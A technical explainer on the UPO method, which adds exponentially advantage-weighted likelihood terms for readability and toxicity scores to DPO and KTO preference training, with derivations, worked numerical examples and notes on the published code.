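# Advantage-weighted likelihood for training language models on graded auxiliary rewards

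## Background: training on rewards that are not preferences

Advantage-weighted likelihood trains a language model on example responses that each have a numerical score. The model learns to imitate the examples, as in ordinary training on text, but examples that scored better than expected for their prompts count for more, and those that scored worse count for less. The technique comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

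Developers usually refine a chat model using people's choices between pairs of responses. They may also care about qualities those people never judged, such as whether a ten-year-old can read the answer. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024), a paper from Pinterest, proposed using advantage-weighted likelihood to add a term based on scores for such qualities to an existing method of preference training. The 2025 journal version, *Unified Preference Optimization*, renamed the method UPO.

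### Imitation, then reinforcement

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. RL researchers call this distribution a policy, and "policy" here always means the language model being trained. The simplest way to train it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of each response in a collection of good ones. SFT weights every example equally and does not use bad responses.

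Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human comparisons of outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs on another 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the policy to score higher under the reward model, on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

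Turning comparisons into a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score r(x,y), the preference reward, and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a coin toss; a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every response for a prompt changes no prediction. DPO, described below, relies on this.

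The last stage typically uses PPO (proximal policy optimization). The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts probability towards the ones that scored well, clipping the update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. The cycle then repeats with new responses, because the policy has changed since the old ones were generated. This sampling is slow, which is a large part of why researchers looked for alternatives.

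Without a constraint, a policy in this loop will learn to produce text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

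RLHF is resource-intensive, but PPO needs only a reward's value on a finished piece of text. A developer who wants simpler language can therefore add a readability score directly to the reward, even though the score is not differentiable with respect to the language model's weights.

### The objective and its optimum

Written out, RLHF maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

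averaged over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy considers unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

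The optimal policy π* multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of the response's reward over β, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version of the proof, which uses π* to rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

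A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference policy toward responses with higher reward. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B a probability of 0.2, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 5, the optimal policy chooses B 23% of the time, barely more than the reference policy does. With β = 0.5 it chooses B 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward.

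The proof does not require the reward to come from human judgments; it holds for any function that returns a number. However, computing π* and sampling from it directly is impractical because π* depends on Z(x), a sum over every text the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. PPO instead gets closer to π* by trial and error.

### DPO and KTO

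Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss on pairs, with y_w the response the person chose and y_l the one they rejected:

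$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Training uses no reward model and no sampling, and as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, π_ref still imposes the KL constraint implicitly. But without a separate reward, a developer has nowhere to add a score. The loss uses only which response in each pair was preferred, not by how much. A developer could relabel the pairs by reading level, but the loss would then treat a response half a grade simpler than its rival the same as one five grades simpler.

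Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does not need preference pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) start from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. They measure each response by the log-ratio log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which by the formula above is the policy's implied reward up to scale and a shift that depends on the prompt. They then subtract a reference point z₀, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy overall. Training maximises a quantity to which a response labelled good contributes σ(β(log-ratio − z₀)) and a response labelled bad contributes σ(β(z₀ − log-ratio)). Because σ flattens out at both ends, responses that the policy already treats as very good or very bad have little further effect. The standard loss needs, and accepts, only a binary label for each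 response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For feedback given as scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using a threshold to separate good from bad and weighting extreme scores more heavily, and they leave losses built on scores to future work.

DPO and KTO both did well against the methods they were meant to replace, on models that are small by current standards. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones; DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO won 57% at its best setting. In one of Ethayarajh and colleagues' comparisons, replacing DPO with KTO on the same data raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. A developer with an extra goal therefore has a reason to keep using this family of losses and look for a way to put the score back into them.

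### Readability and safety as rewards

An auxiliary reward is a computable function R(x,y) that stands for a goal of the developer. Badrinath and colleagues built theirs from two ingredients. For readability they had in mind a tutoring chatbot for children between the 4th and 9th grades of American schooling, roughly ages nine to fifteen. The Python library textstat assigns a text a school grade, and the reward is

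$$r_{\mathrm{read}}(y) = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{9 - \mathrm{grade}(y)}{5},\, 0\right),\, 1\right).$$

Text at grade 4 or below earns 1, text at grade 6.5 earns 0.5, and anything at grade 9 or above earns 0.

For safety they used toxic-bert, a publicly available classifier that gives six probabilities for a text, covering toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit material. The reward is one minus the highest of the six. A response that scores 0.02 in five categories and 0.40 for insults earns 0.60. (The 2024 posting printed the formula with the maximum in the wrong place, so that a response would have earned credit for its least offensive category; the later version has it right.)

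By default, the combined reward is 0.95 times safety plus 0.05 times readability. Badrinath and colleagues chose these weights on the intuition that preventing toxicity matters more, and did not tune them for their main results. With these weights, going from grade 9 to grade 4 changes the total by only 0.05, while going from a definite insult to harmless text can change it by 0.95.

Preference labels do not always cover such goals. The labellers may have had no reason to think about them. For example, an adult choosing the better explanation of sleepiness after lunch is unlikely to penalise the word "postprandial". Goals can also conflict, as when a user asks for the worst swear words and the most helpful answer is also the most obscene. In other cases, the relevant examples are rare. The UPO experiments used a mixture of three public preference datasets (Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless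 dialogues, OpenAssistant and SHP), and the classifier marked fewer than 5% of the responses as unsafe.

Badrinath and colleagues report that in that mixture, the chosen response was less readable than the rejected one in 54.1% of pairs and less safe in 22.2%. If labels were unrelated to reading level, about half the chosen responses would be harder to read (fewer if some pairs tie), so 54.1% suggests that the labels are only weakly related to readability and slightly favour difficult text. Training on them can still change a model's reading level considerably. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model in the same experiments wrote at an average grade of 7.55 after SFT, 8.78 after DPO and 9.45 after KTO, which puts the KTO model above the range that receives the tutoring reward.

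The safety figure counts any pair in which the chosen response scored even slightly worse, by more than 0.001. Since fewer than 5% of responses were unsafe, fewer than 10% of pairs can contain an unsafe response, so more than half of the 22.2% must be pairs in which the classifier passed both responses. In most of the conflicting pairs, then, the chosen response is harmless but slightly less so than the rejected one. Still, a method that sees only the labels gets a weak and sometimes wrong signal about toxicity.

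Badrinath and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that pairs are the wrong format. Ranking n responses to a prompt exactly takes on the order of n log n comparisons, as sorting a list does, and n here is the number of texts a model could write. The bound is sound but proves less than it appears to, because no one trains a model to rank every text exactly; a model generalises from the pairs it has. The better argument is that scoring any response for readability takes almost no computation, so buying human comparisons to recover that score would be wasteful.

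### Value, advantage and the source of the responses

A raw score can mislead, because prompts differ. An answer at grade 8 earns a readability reward of 0.2 whether the question was about contract law or about what cows eat, though it is admirably plain in one case and needlessly hard in the other. RL deals with this by learning a value V(x), an estimate of the reward to expect on prompt x, and subtracting it. The difference is the advantage:

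$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x).$$

If the expected reward is 0.05 for the legal question and 0.7 for the one about cows, a score of 0.2 becomes an advantage of +0.15 for the legal question and −0.5 for the one about cows. In UPO, a small network attached to the language model estimates the expected reward by learning to predict the auxiliary reward from the prompt.

Where the scored responses come from also matters. Training is on-policy when the current policy has just generated them, as in RLHF with PPO, and offline when they come from a fixed dataset, as they normally do in DPO and KTO. UPO is offline. The distribution of responses in a fixed dataset may differ from that of the reference policy. For instance, the response pairs in Anthropic's dialogues came from a large model that Rafailov and colleagues could not identify.

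UPO keeps a preference loss such as KTO's or DPO's and adds the log-likelihood of each response in the dataset, weighted by the exponential of that response's scaled advantage. The added term trains the policy on graded auxiliary scores without sampling new responses or comparing each response with another.

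## Derivation: from a reward to a weighted likelihood

Robotics researchers used exponential weights to train policies long before anyone applied them to chat models. UPO takes most of its components from related algorithms published between 2007 and 2021.

### The earlier algorithms

Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression in 2007 to train robot controllers. The robot tries some actions and receives a reward for each. The algorithm converts each reward into a positive weight, then refits the policy to those actions, with higher-reward actions counting for more. The cycle then repeats with the new policy. Each update is a regression, much like SFT with unequal weights.

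In 2019 Peng and colleagues published advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which computes the weights from advantages instead of raw rewards. The two grade 8 answers mentioned earlier, one about contract law and one about cows, would both get a weight of 2.72 under exp(5R), but under exp(5A) the legal answer gets 2.12 and the one about cows gets 0.08. AWR can also learn from actions that earlier versions of the policy took, so it does not have to discard old trials after every update.

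A robot takes many actions in a row, and AWR estimates how good an action was from the rewards that followed it. Those rewards also depend on everything the robot did afterwards, which makes the estimate noisy. AWAC (Nair et al., 2020) instead trains a critic, a network that predicts the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. The critic's training target is the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate of later rewards, a method called bootstrapping. AWAC starts from a fixed dataset and then continues with new trials.

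Bootstrapping can fail badly when training uses only a fixed dataset. To estimate future reward, the critic has to score the action the policy would take next, and if the dataset contains nothing like that action, the score is a guess. The policy then shifts towards actions whose scores are too high. Implicit Q-learning (IQL; Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids scoring such actions by learning the value of a situation from recorded actions only. It uses an asymmetric squared error, which moves the estimate from the average value of the recorded actions towards the value of the best one. It then trains the policy with AWR's weights.

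Robotics researchers still use these parts together. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) trains policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It uses IQL's critic and value losses and weights each recorded movement by the exponential of its advantage. The policy generates movements by flow matching, which gradually transforms random noise into a movement. Computing a movement's likelihood under such a model is intractable, so *CounterAlign* applies the weights to the flow-matching loss instead of the log-likelihood. It also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter overestimation.

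Badrinath and colleagues treat a whole chat response as a single action, so there are no later actions whose consequences a critic would have to predict, and a program can compute R(x,y) as soon as the text is complete. UPO therefore has no critic and no bootstrapping. It keeps AWR's exponential weights and learned value function, AWAC's method of fitting the policy to a target distribution, and IQL's asymmetric loss for fitting the value function.

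### UPO's loss, line by line

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective and adds the auxiliary advantage, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the preference reward r:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)+\alpha A(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The coefficient α sets the weight of the developer's goal relative to the labellers' preferences. At this stage, using the advantage A instead of the reward R does not change which policy is best, because the two differ by V(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt.

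The objective has the same form as before, with a different reward, so its optimum does too:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\alpha A(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

One way to continue is the way DPO does, by solving for r and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model. Z(x) and V(x) both cancel, and the loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\alpha\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\right).$$

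This is DPO's loss with a margin that depends on the difference in auxiliary reward. Badrinath and colleagues derive it but consider it insufficient in practice. UPO uses an ordinary preference loss and handles the auxiliary reward separately. (The last lines of the derivation in their appendix have the two log-ratios in the wrong order.)

To separate the two rewards, they use the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

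$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}A(x,y)\big)}_{\text{auxiliary target}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\big)}_{\text{preference factor}}.$$

Call the first factor, once normalised, π_aux. It is the policy a developer would want who cared only about the auxiliary reward and about staying near the reference policy. Its normalising constant is

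$$Z_{\mathrm{aux}}(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}A(x,y)\big).$$

UPO gives each factor its own term in the loss. The preference loss corresponds to the preference factor, and a second term moves the policy towards π_aux. Proving that the sum of the two losses has its minimum at π* requires a separate argument, because splitting the formula does not establish it.

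The second term measures the distance to π_aux by the forward KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{aux}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{aux}}(y\mid x)\log\pi_{\mathrm{aux}}(y\mid x)-\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{aux}}(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The first sum does not involve the policy, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second sum. That would be SFT on responses drawn from π_aux, if anyone could draw them. Substituting the formula for π_aux removes the need:

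$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{aux}}(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_{\mathrm{aux}}(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}A(x,y)\big)\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the reference policy, with a weight on each. The reverse KL divergence would average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires either fresh samples during training or importance sampling, which corrects old samples by a ratio of probabilities. Badrinath and colleagues rejected the first as slow and the second as unstable, and ran no experiments with reverse KL. The two divergences also penalise different errors. Forward KL is large when the policy gives little probability to responses that are common under the target π_aux, and reverse KL is large when the policy often produces responses that are rare under it. Both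 are zero when the policy matches the target exactly.

Two simplifications remain. Badrinath and colleagues drop the factor 1/Z_aux(x), and they replace the average over the reference policy's responses with an average over the dataset D, which assumes that the dataset looks like a sample from the reference policy. They multiply what is left by γ and add it to the preference objective. Written as a loss to minimise, the result is

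$$L_{\mathrm{UPO}}=L_{\mathrm{pref}}-\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}A(x,y)\big)\,\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big],$$

where L_pref is the loss of KTO, DPO or a similar method. Its gradient with respect to the language model's weights is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{UPO}}=\nabla L_{\mathrm{pref}}-\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}A(x,y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

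Apart from its weight, each response contributes exactly what it would contribute in SFT. (The algorithm box in the 2024 posting attaches γ to the preference objective instead; the equations in both versions and the published code attach it to the likelihood.)

The weight exponent α/β controls how much more weight high-scoring responses get than low-scoring ones. When it is zero, every weight is 1 and the term is plain SFT. The factor γ scales the whole term, so raising it also strengthens the imitation of average responses. The derivation uses the same β as the preference loss, but Badrinath and colleagues note that setting the exponent independently may work better.

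### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose the auxiliary reward is readability alone, the weight exponent is 5, and the value of the prompt is 0.5. The reference policy can give three responses, written at grades 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, which score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Response | Score | Advantage | Weight | Reference probability | Probability × weight | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
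| Grade 4.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 7.39 | 0.20 | 1.478 | 0.73 |
| Grade 6.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| Grade 8.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.135 | 0.30 | 0.041 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 2.018, and dividing each by this sum gives the target. The probability of the simplest response rises from a fifth to almost three quarters, and that of the hardest falls to nearly zero.

No weight is negative, so training on any response in the table raises that response's own probability. The two harder responses still become less likely because probabilities add up to one, and raising the log-probability of the simplest response with a weight of 7.39 lowers the other probabilities faster than their own small weights raise them. Training stops changing the probabilities once the policy reaches 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02.

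Under the default reward, safety affects the weights far more than readability does. Simpler language can multiply a weight by at most exp(0.25), about 1.28, whereas replacing a definite insult with harmless text can multiply it by up to exp(4.75), about 116. Since unsafe responses were rare in the training data, most advantages must have been small and most weights close to 1. UPO's extra term should therefore act much like SFT on a dataset with the toxic responses removed, plus a mild preference for simple language.

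### The value head and the published code

The value head, the network that estimates V(x), has three layers. It learns by expectile regression, IQL's lopsided squared error. With u = R(x,y) − V(x) as the error on one response, the loss is

$$L_2^{\tau}(u)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2,$$

where the indicator **1**(u < 0) is 1 when the response scored below the estimate and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 both kinds of error cost the same, and the best V is the mean score. At τ = 0.9 an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too high, so V settles well above the mean. In the example, the mean score under the reference policy is 0.46 and the 0.9 expectile is 0.73.

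IQL needs a high τ because it trains its critic on the value, which estimates what a good policy could still earn later. UPO has no later rewards to estimate, so it uses the value only as a baseline for the weights. The choice of τ therefore matters less in UPO, but it still has some effect.

Badrinath and colleagues stop gradients in two places. The value loss does not update the language model beneath the value head, so learning to predict reading levels cannot change how the model writes. The code also treats V as a constant when it computes the weights. Otherwise, training could lower the weighted loss by raising V, which would shrink every weight, and so the whole term, towards zero whatever the policy does.

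The total loss includes the value loss, multiplied by 0.1. The code leaves out the weighted likelihood until a step counter passes 100, so that the value head can learn something first. According to a comment in the code, this delay has little impact.

The code departs from the derivation in one line, which divides each response's log-probability by the response's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). For a single prompt, maximising a weighted log-likelihood makes the policy's probability for each response proportional to the response's frequency times its weight. Here the effective weight is exp((α/β)A) divided by length, which introduces a preference for shorter responses that the derivation does not contain. If a dataset contains a 50-token and a 150-token answer equally often, and both have the same advantage, maximising the term gives the short one 75% of the probability.

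The printed settings are ambiguous about an important number, the multiplier on R − V. The code uses a variable called temperature, with no division by β, and Badrinath and colleagues list "a temperature term of 0.5 (α = 0.5)". If the variable held 0.5, the weights in the example would be 1.22, 1 and 0.82, and the term would barely differ from SFT. However, their analysis of random rewards gives α/β as 5, which implies β = 0.1 if α = 0.5. The derivation also multiplies R − V by α/β, so 5 is the more plausible value, but someone reproducing the method should check it.

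### Why the weights are never negative

An exponential is always positive, so UPO trains the policy to imitate every response in the dataset at least a little. In the example, the response at grade 8.5 still gets about 1/55 of the weight of the response at grade 4.5.

Subtracting the value can make this worse. Suppose a user asks for insults, and both recorded answers are insulting and score 0.1. If the value head has learned to predict about 0.1 for this prompt, the advantages are near zero and both answers get a weight of about 1, the same as a harmless answer to a harmless question. Measuring each response against its prompt removes the unfairness between the legal question and the one about cows, but it also removes the information that every answer to a prompt was bad, and the method can only reweight the responses it has.

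UPO also trains the model to imitate responses that the labellers rejected, because the likelihood term does not use the preference labels. Badrinath and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a rejected response with a good auxiliary score can gain probability regardless of the response it was paired with. But a rejected response with an average score has a weight of 1, so the likelihood term pushes its probability up while the preference term pushes it down.

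The settings allow a rough estimate of which term has the stronger effect on a rejected response. With β = 0.1, KTO's loss changes by at most β/4, or 0.025, for each unit of the response's log-probability. This maximum occurs when the log-ratio is near the reference point, as it is at the start of training. The likelihood term acts in the opposite direction, and its effect per unit is γ times the weight divided by the response's length, assuming the code averages both losses over the same batch. For a 100-token response with an average score and γ = 0.5, that is 0.005, a fifth of KTO's maximum. If the same response has a weight of 7.39, the effect is 0.037, and the likelihood term is stronger. Without the division by length, the effect on the average response would be 0.5, twenty times KTO's maximum, which may be why the term is divided by length.

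KTO's push also fades as the rejected response becomes less likely, because σ flattens out, while the likelihood term's pull stays constant. The two eventually balance, which stops the probability of rejected text from falling further. The likelihood term may also help keep responses from growing too long. When Badrinath and colleagues evaluated versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the median response after KTO or DPO was more than five times as long as the dataset's chosen response, which they suspect reflects rambling. Responses after UPO or SFT were about as long as the chosen ones. Constant imitation of real responses would produce that result whatever the auxiliary reward measured.

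They also tested an uninformative reward, drawing R at random between 0 and 1 for each response. With V = 0.5, the weights average 2.42, or 1.21 after multiplication by γ, and the term amounts to SFT with noisy weights on both chosen and rejected responses. GPT-4 preferred the resulting 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 47.4% of the time, against 44.4% for UPO with the real reward and 41.8% for KTO alone. Each margin of error is above four points, so these results don't reliably rank the three. The random reward did no visible harm, which suggests that any gain in general quality over KTO comes from imitating the responses rather than from the reward.

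If the weight were the advantage itself, including its sign, training could push the policy away from bad responses. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generators. For each prompt, it generates a group of 24 images, subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, and divides by a standard deviation. It multiplies each image's training loss by the resulting advantage, which pulls the model towards images with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. The three responses in the example would get weights of +0.4, 0 and −0.4 before any division by a standard deviation. Training would ignore the average response and push away from the worst one as hard as it pulls towards the best.

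Signed weights are easier to control when the samples are fresh. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a loss that rewards lowering it has no minimum. When the policy generates its own samples, training stops pushing it away from a bad output once it stops producing that output. In a fixed dataset, the bad output comes back on every pass, however unlikely it has become. Xue and colleagues generate new images for every update and add a KL penalty. UPO has no fresh samples. Its exponential weights avoid the problem because they are never negative, but they also train the model to imitate some poor text.

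When (α/β)A is small, the exponential weight exp((α/β)A) is approximately 1 + (α/β)A, which is plain SFT plus a signed advantage weight. At α/β = 0.5, the approximation gives 1.2, 1 and 0.8 for the three responses, close to the exact 1.22, 1 and 0.82. At α/β = 5, it gives 3, 1 and −1, while the exact weights are 7.39, 1 and 0.135. UPO is therefore mostly imitation with a small correction for the reward when α/β is low, and it resembles SFT on only the best responses when α/β is high.

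### The missing normalising constant

Badrinath and colleagues drop 1/Z_aux(x) because it does not depend on the language model's weights. For a single prompt, this does not move the minimum of the loss, since the factor is a constant. But training averages the loss over prompts, and Z_aux(x) differs between them. In the example, Z_aux is 2.02. For a prompt whose responses all score the same, with V equal to that score, it is exactly 1. Without the factor 1/Z_aux(x), the first prompt counts about twice as much as the second.

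One network answers every prompt, so fitting some prompts more closely can make it fit others less well. Leaving out the constant also changes the balance with the preference loss, because the likelihood term has an effective strength of γZ_aux(x) on each prompt. With γ = 0.5, this is about 1.0 for the example and 0.5 for the prompt whose responses all score alike. When V is the mean score, prompts with varied scores always get the extra weight. A developer might want this, since those are the prompts on which the model can learn something from the reward, but the derivation doesn't require it.

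The value V matters only when the normalizing constant Z_aux(x) is dropped. In the exact formula for π_aux, changing V multiplies every weight for a prompt by the same number, and dividing by Z_aux(x) cancels that number. Without the division, it stays in the weights. If the value head underestimates a prompt's value by 0.1, all the prompt's weights grow by a factor of exp(0.5), or 1.65. An underestimate of 0.2 makes the factor 2.72.

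The right value would make the constant unnecessary. Since V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it comes out of the average:

$$Z_{\mathrm{aux}}(x)=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}V(x)\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}R(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

Setting this to 1 and solving for V gives

$$V(x)=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}R(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

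In the example, this value is 0.640, and the weights become 3.66, 0.50 and 0.067. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02, which need no further normalization.

The formula is a soft maximum. With a small weight exponent it is close to the mean score, and as the exponent grows it approaches the score of the best response. An expectile covers the same range, from the mean at τ = 0.5 towards the best score as τ approaches 1, so it can serve as an approximation. How good the approximation is depends on τ:

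| Value used for the three-response prompt | V | Total weight Z_aux |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (τ = 0.5) | 0.46 | 2.47 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Soft maximum | 0.64 | 1 |

An expectile with τ of about 0.82 would match the soft maximum for this prompt, but for a prompt with two equally likely responses that score 0.45 and 0.55, the matching τ is 0.56. No single τ suits all prompts, because doubling every gap between scores doubles an expectile's distance from the mean, whereas the soft maximum depends on how large the spread of scores is relative to β/α. A high τ can still help. The two prompts have total weights of 0.99 and 0.88 at τ = 0.82, compared with 2.47 and 1.03 at τ = 0.5. Badrinath and colleagues do not report the τ they trained with, and their analysis of random rewards assumes 0.5 for simplicity.

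A different value loss would remove the need for the approximation. The average of

$$\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}(R-V)\big)+\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}V$$

over the reference policy's responses is smallest exactly when the average weight is 1, as setting its derivative with respect to V to zero confirms. It is as cheap to compute as the expectile loss, but it is more sensitive to rare high scores. At a weight exponent of 5, a response that scores 0.8 above the current estimate pulls V upward about 55 times as hard as one that scores 0.8 below it pulls V downward.

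## What the method assumes about the reference policy

UPO's derivation ends with an average over the reference policy's responses, but the code averages over the training set. Badrinath and colleagues switch from one to the other in a single line and don't discuss when the switch is safe. If the two distributions differ, the weighted likelihood trains the model towards a different policy from the one in the derivation.

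### The policy that the weighted term fits

Write μ(y|x) for the data distribution. For a single prompt, and leaving out the code's division by length, the weighted term is

$$\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}A(x,y)\big)\,\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Since maximising a weighted log-likelihood makes each probability proportional to frequency times weight, the term fits

$$\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\mu(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}A(x,y)\big),$$

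whereas the intended target has π_ref in place of μ. Suppose that in the earlier example with three responses, simple answers are scarcer in the dataset than under the reference policy:

| Response | Reference probability | Intended target | Data probability | Target from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Grade 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Grade 8.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

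The term still favours simple language, but the policy it fits gives the simplest answer less than half the time instead of almost three quarters.

The mismatch has the same effect as adding (β/α) log(μ/π_ref) to the auxiliary reward. At a weight exponent of 5, a response that is twice as common in the data as under the reference policy gets a bonus of 0.14. Under the default reward, going from grade 9 to grade 4 adds only 0.05, so a mismatch of this size can outweigh readability. Safety is much less vulnerable, because μ/π_ref would have to be about 116 to offset its full range of 0.95.

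The source of the responses changes the optimum for weighted likelihood. It doesn't change DPO's optimum if the pairs cover every response and the model can represent the solution, because each pair's expected loss is smallest when β times the log-ratio gap equals the difference in preference reward, however often the pair appears. The data distribution then affects only how accurately a finite dataset determines DPO's optimum. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) notes that some theoretical work assumes the reference policy generated the responses, while some allows another source.

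### Who wrote the responses

None of the three datasets in the UPO experiments came from the Pythia or LLaMA models being trained. Anthropic's dialogues contain responses from its own language models, volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, and SHP consists of Reddit comments, with users' votes used as preference labels. Reddit's influence is visible in the trained models' responses. When an unhappy aerospace engineer asked for career advice, the KTO model responded as if it were a first-year doctoral student, the DPO model as if it had eight years in the profession, and the UPO model as if it too had an engineering career.

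SFT narrows the gap between the reference policy and the distribution of the training data. If the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommended fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference policy. SFT is the weighted term with every weight set to 1, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, it would make the reference policy equal to the distribution it was trained on.

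However, UPO's weighted term covers rejected responses as well as chosen ones. If 30% of the chosen responses and 50% of the rejected ones are sarcastic, perfect SFT on the chosen responses yields a reference policy that is sarcastic 30% of the time, while the weighted term is computed on data that is 40% sarcastic. SFT is also never perfect, particularly with small models and a single pass over the data.

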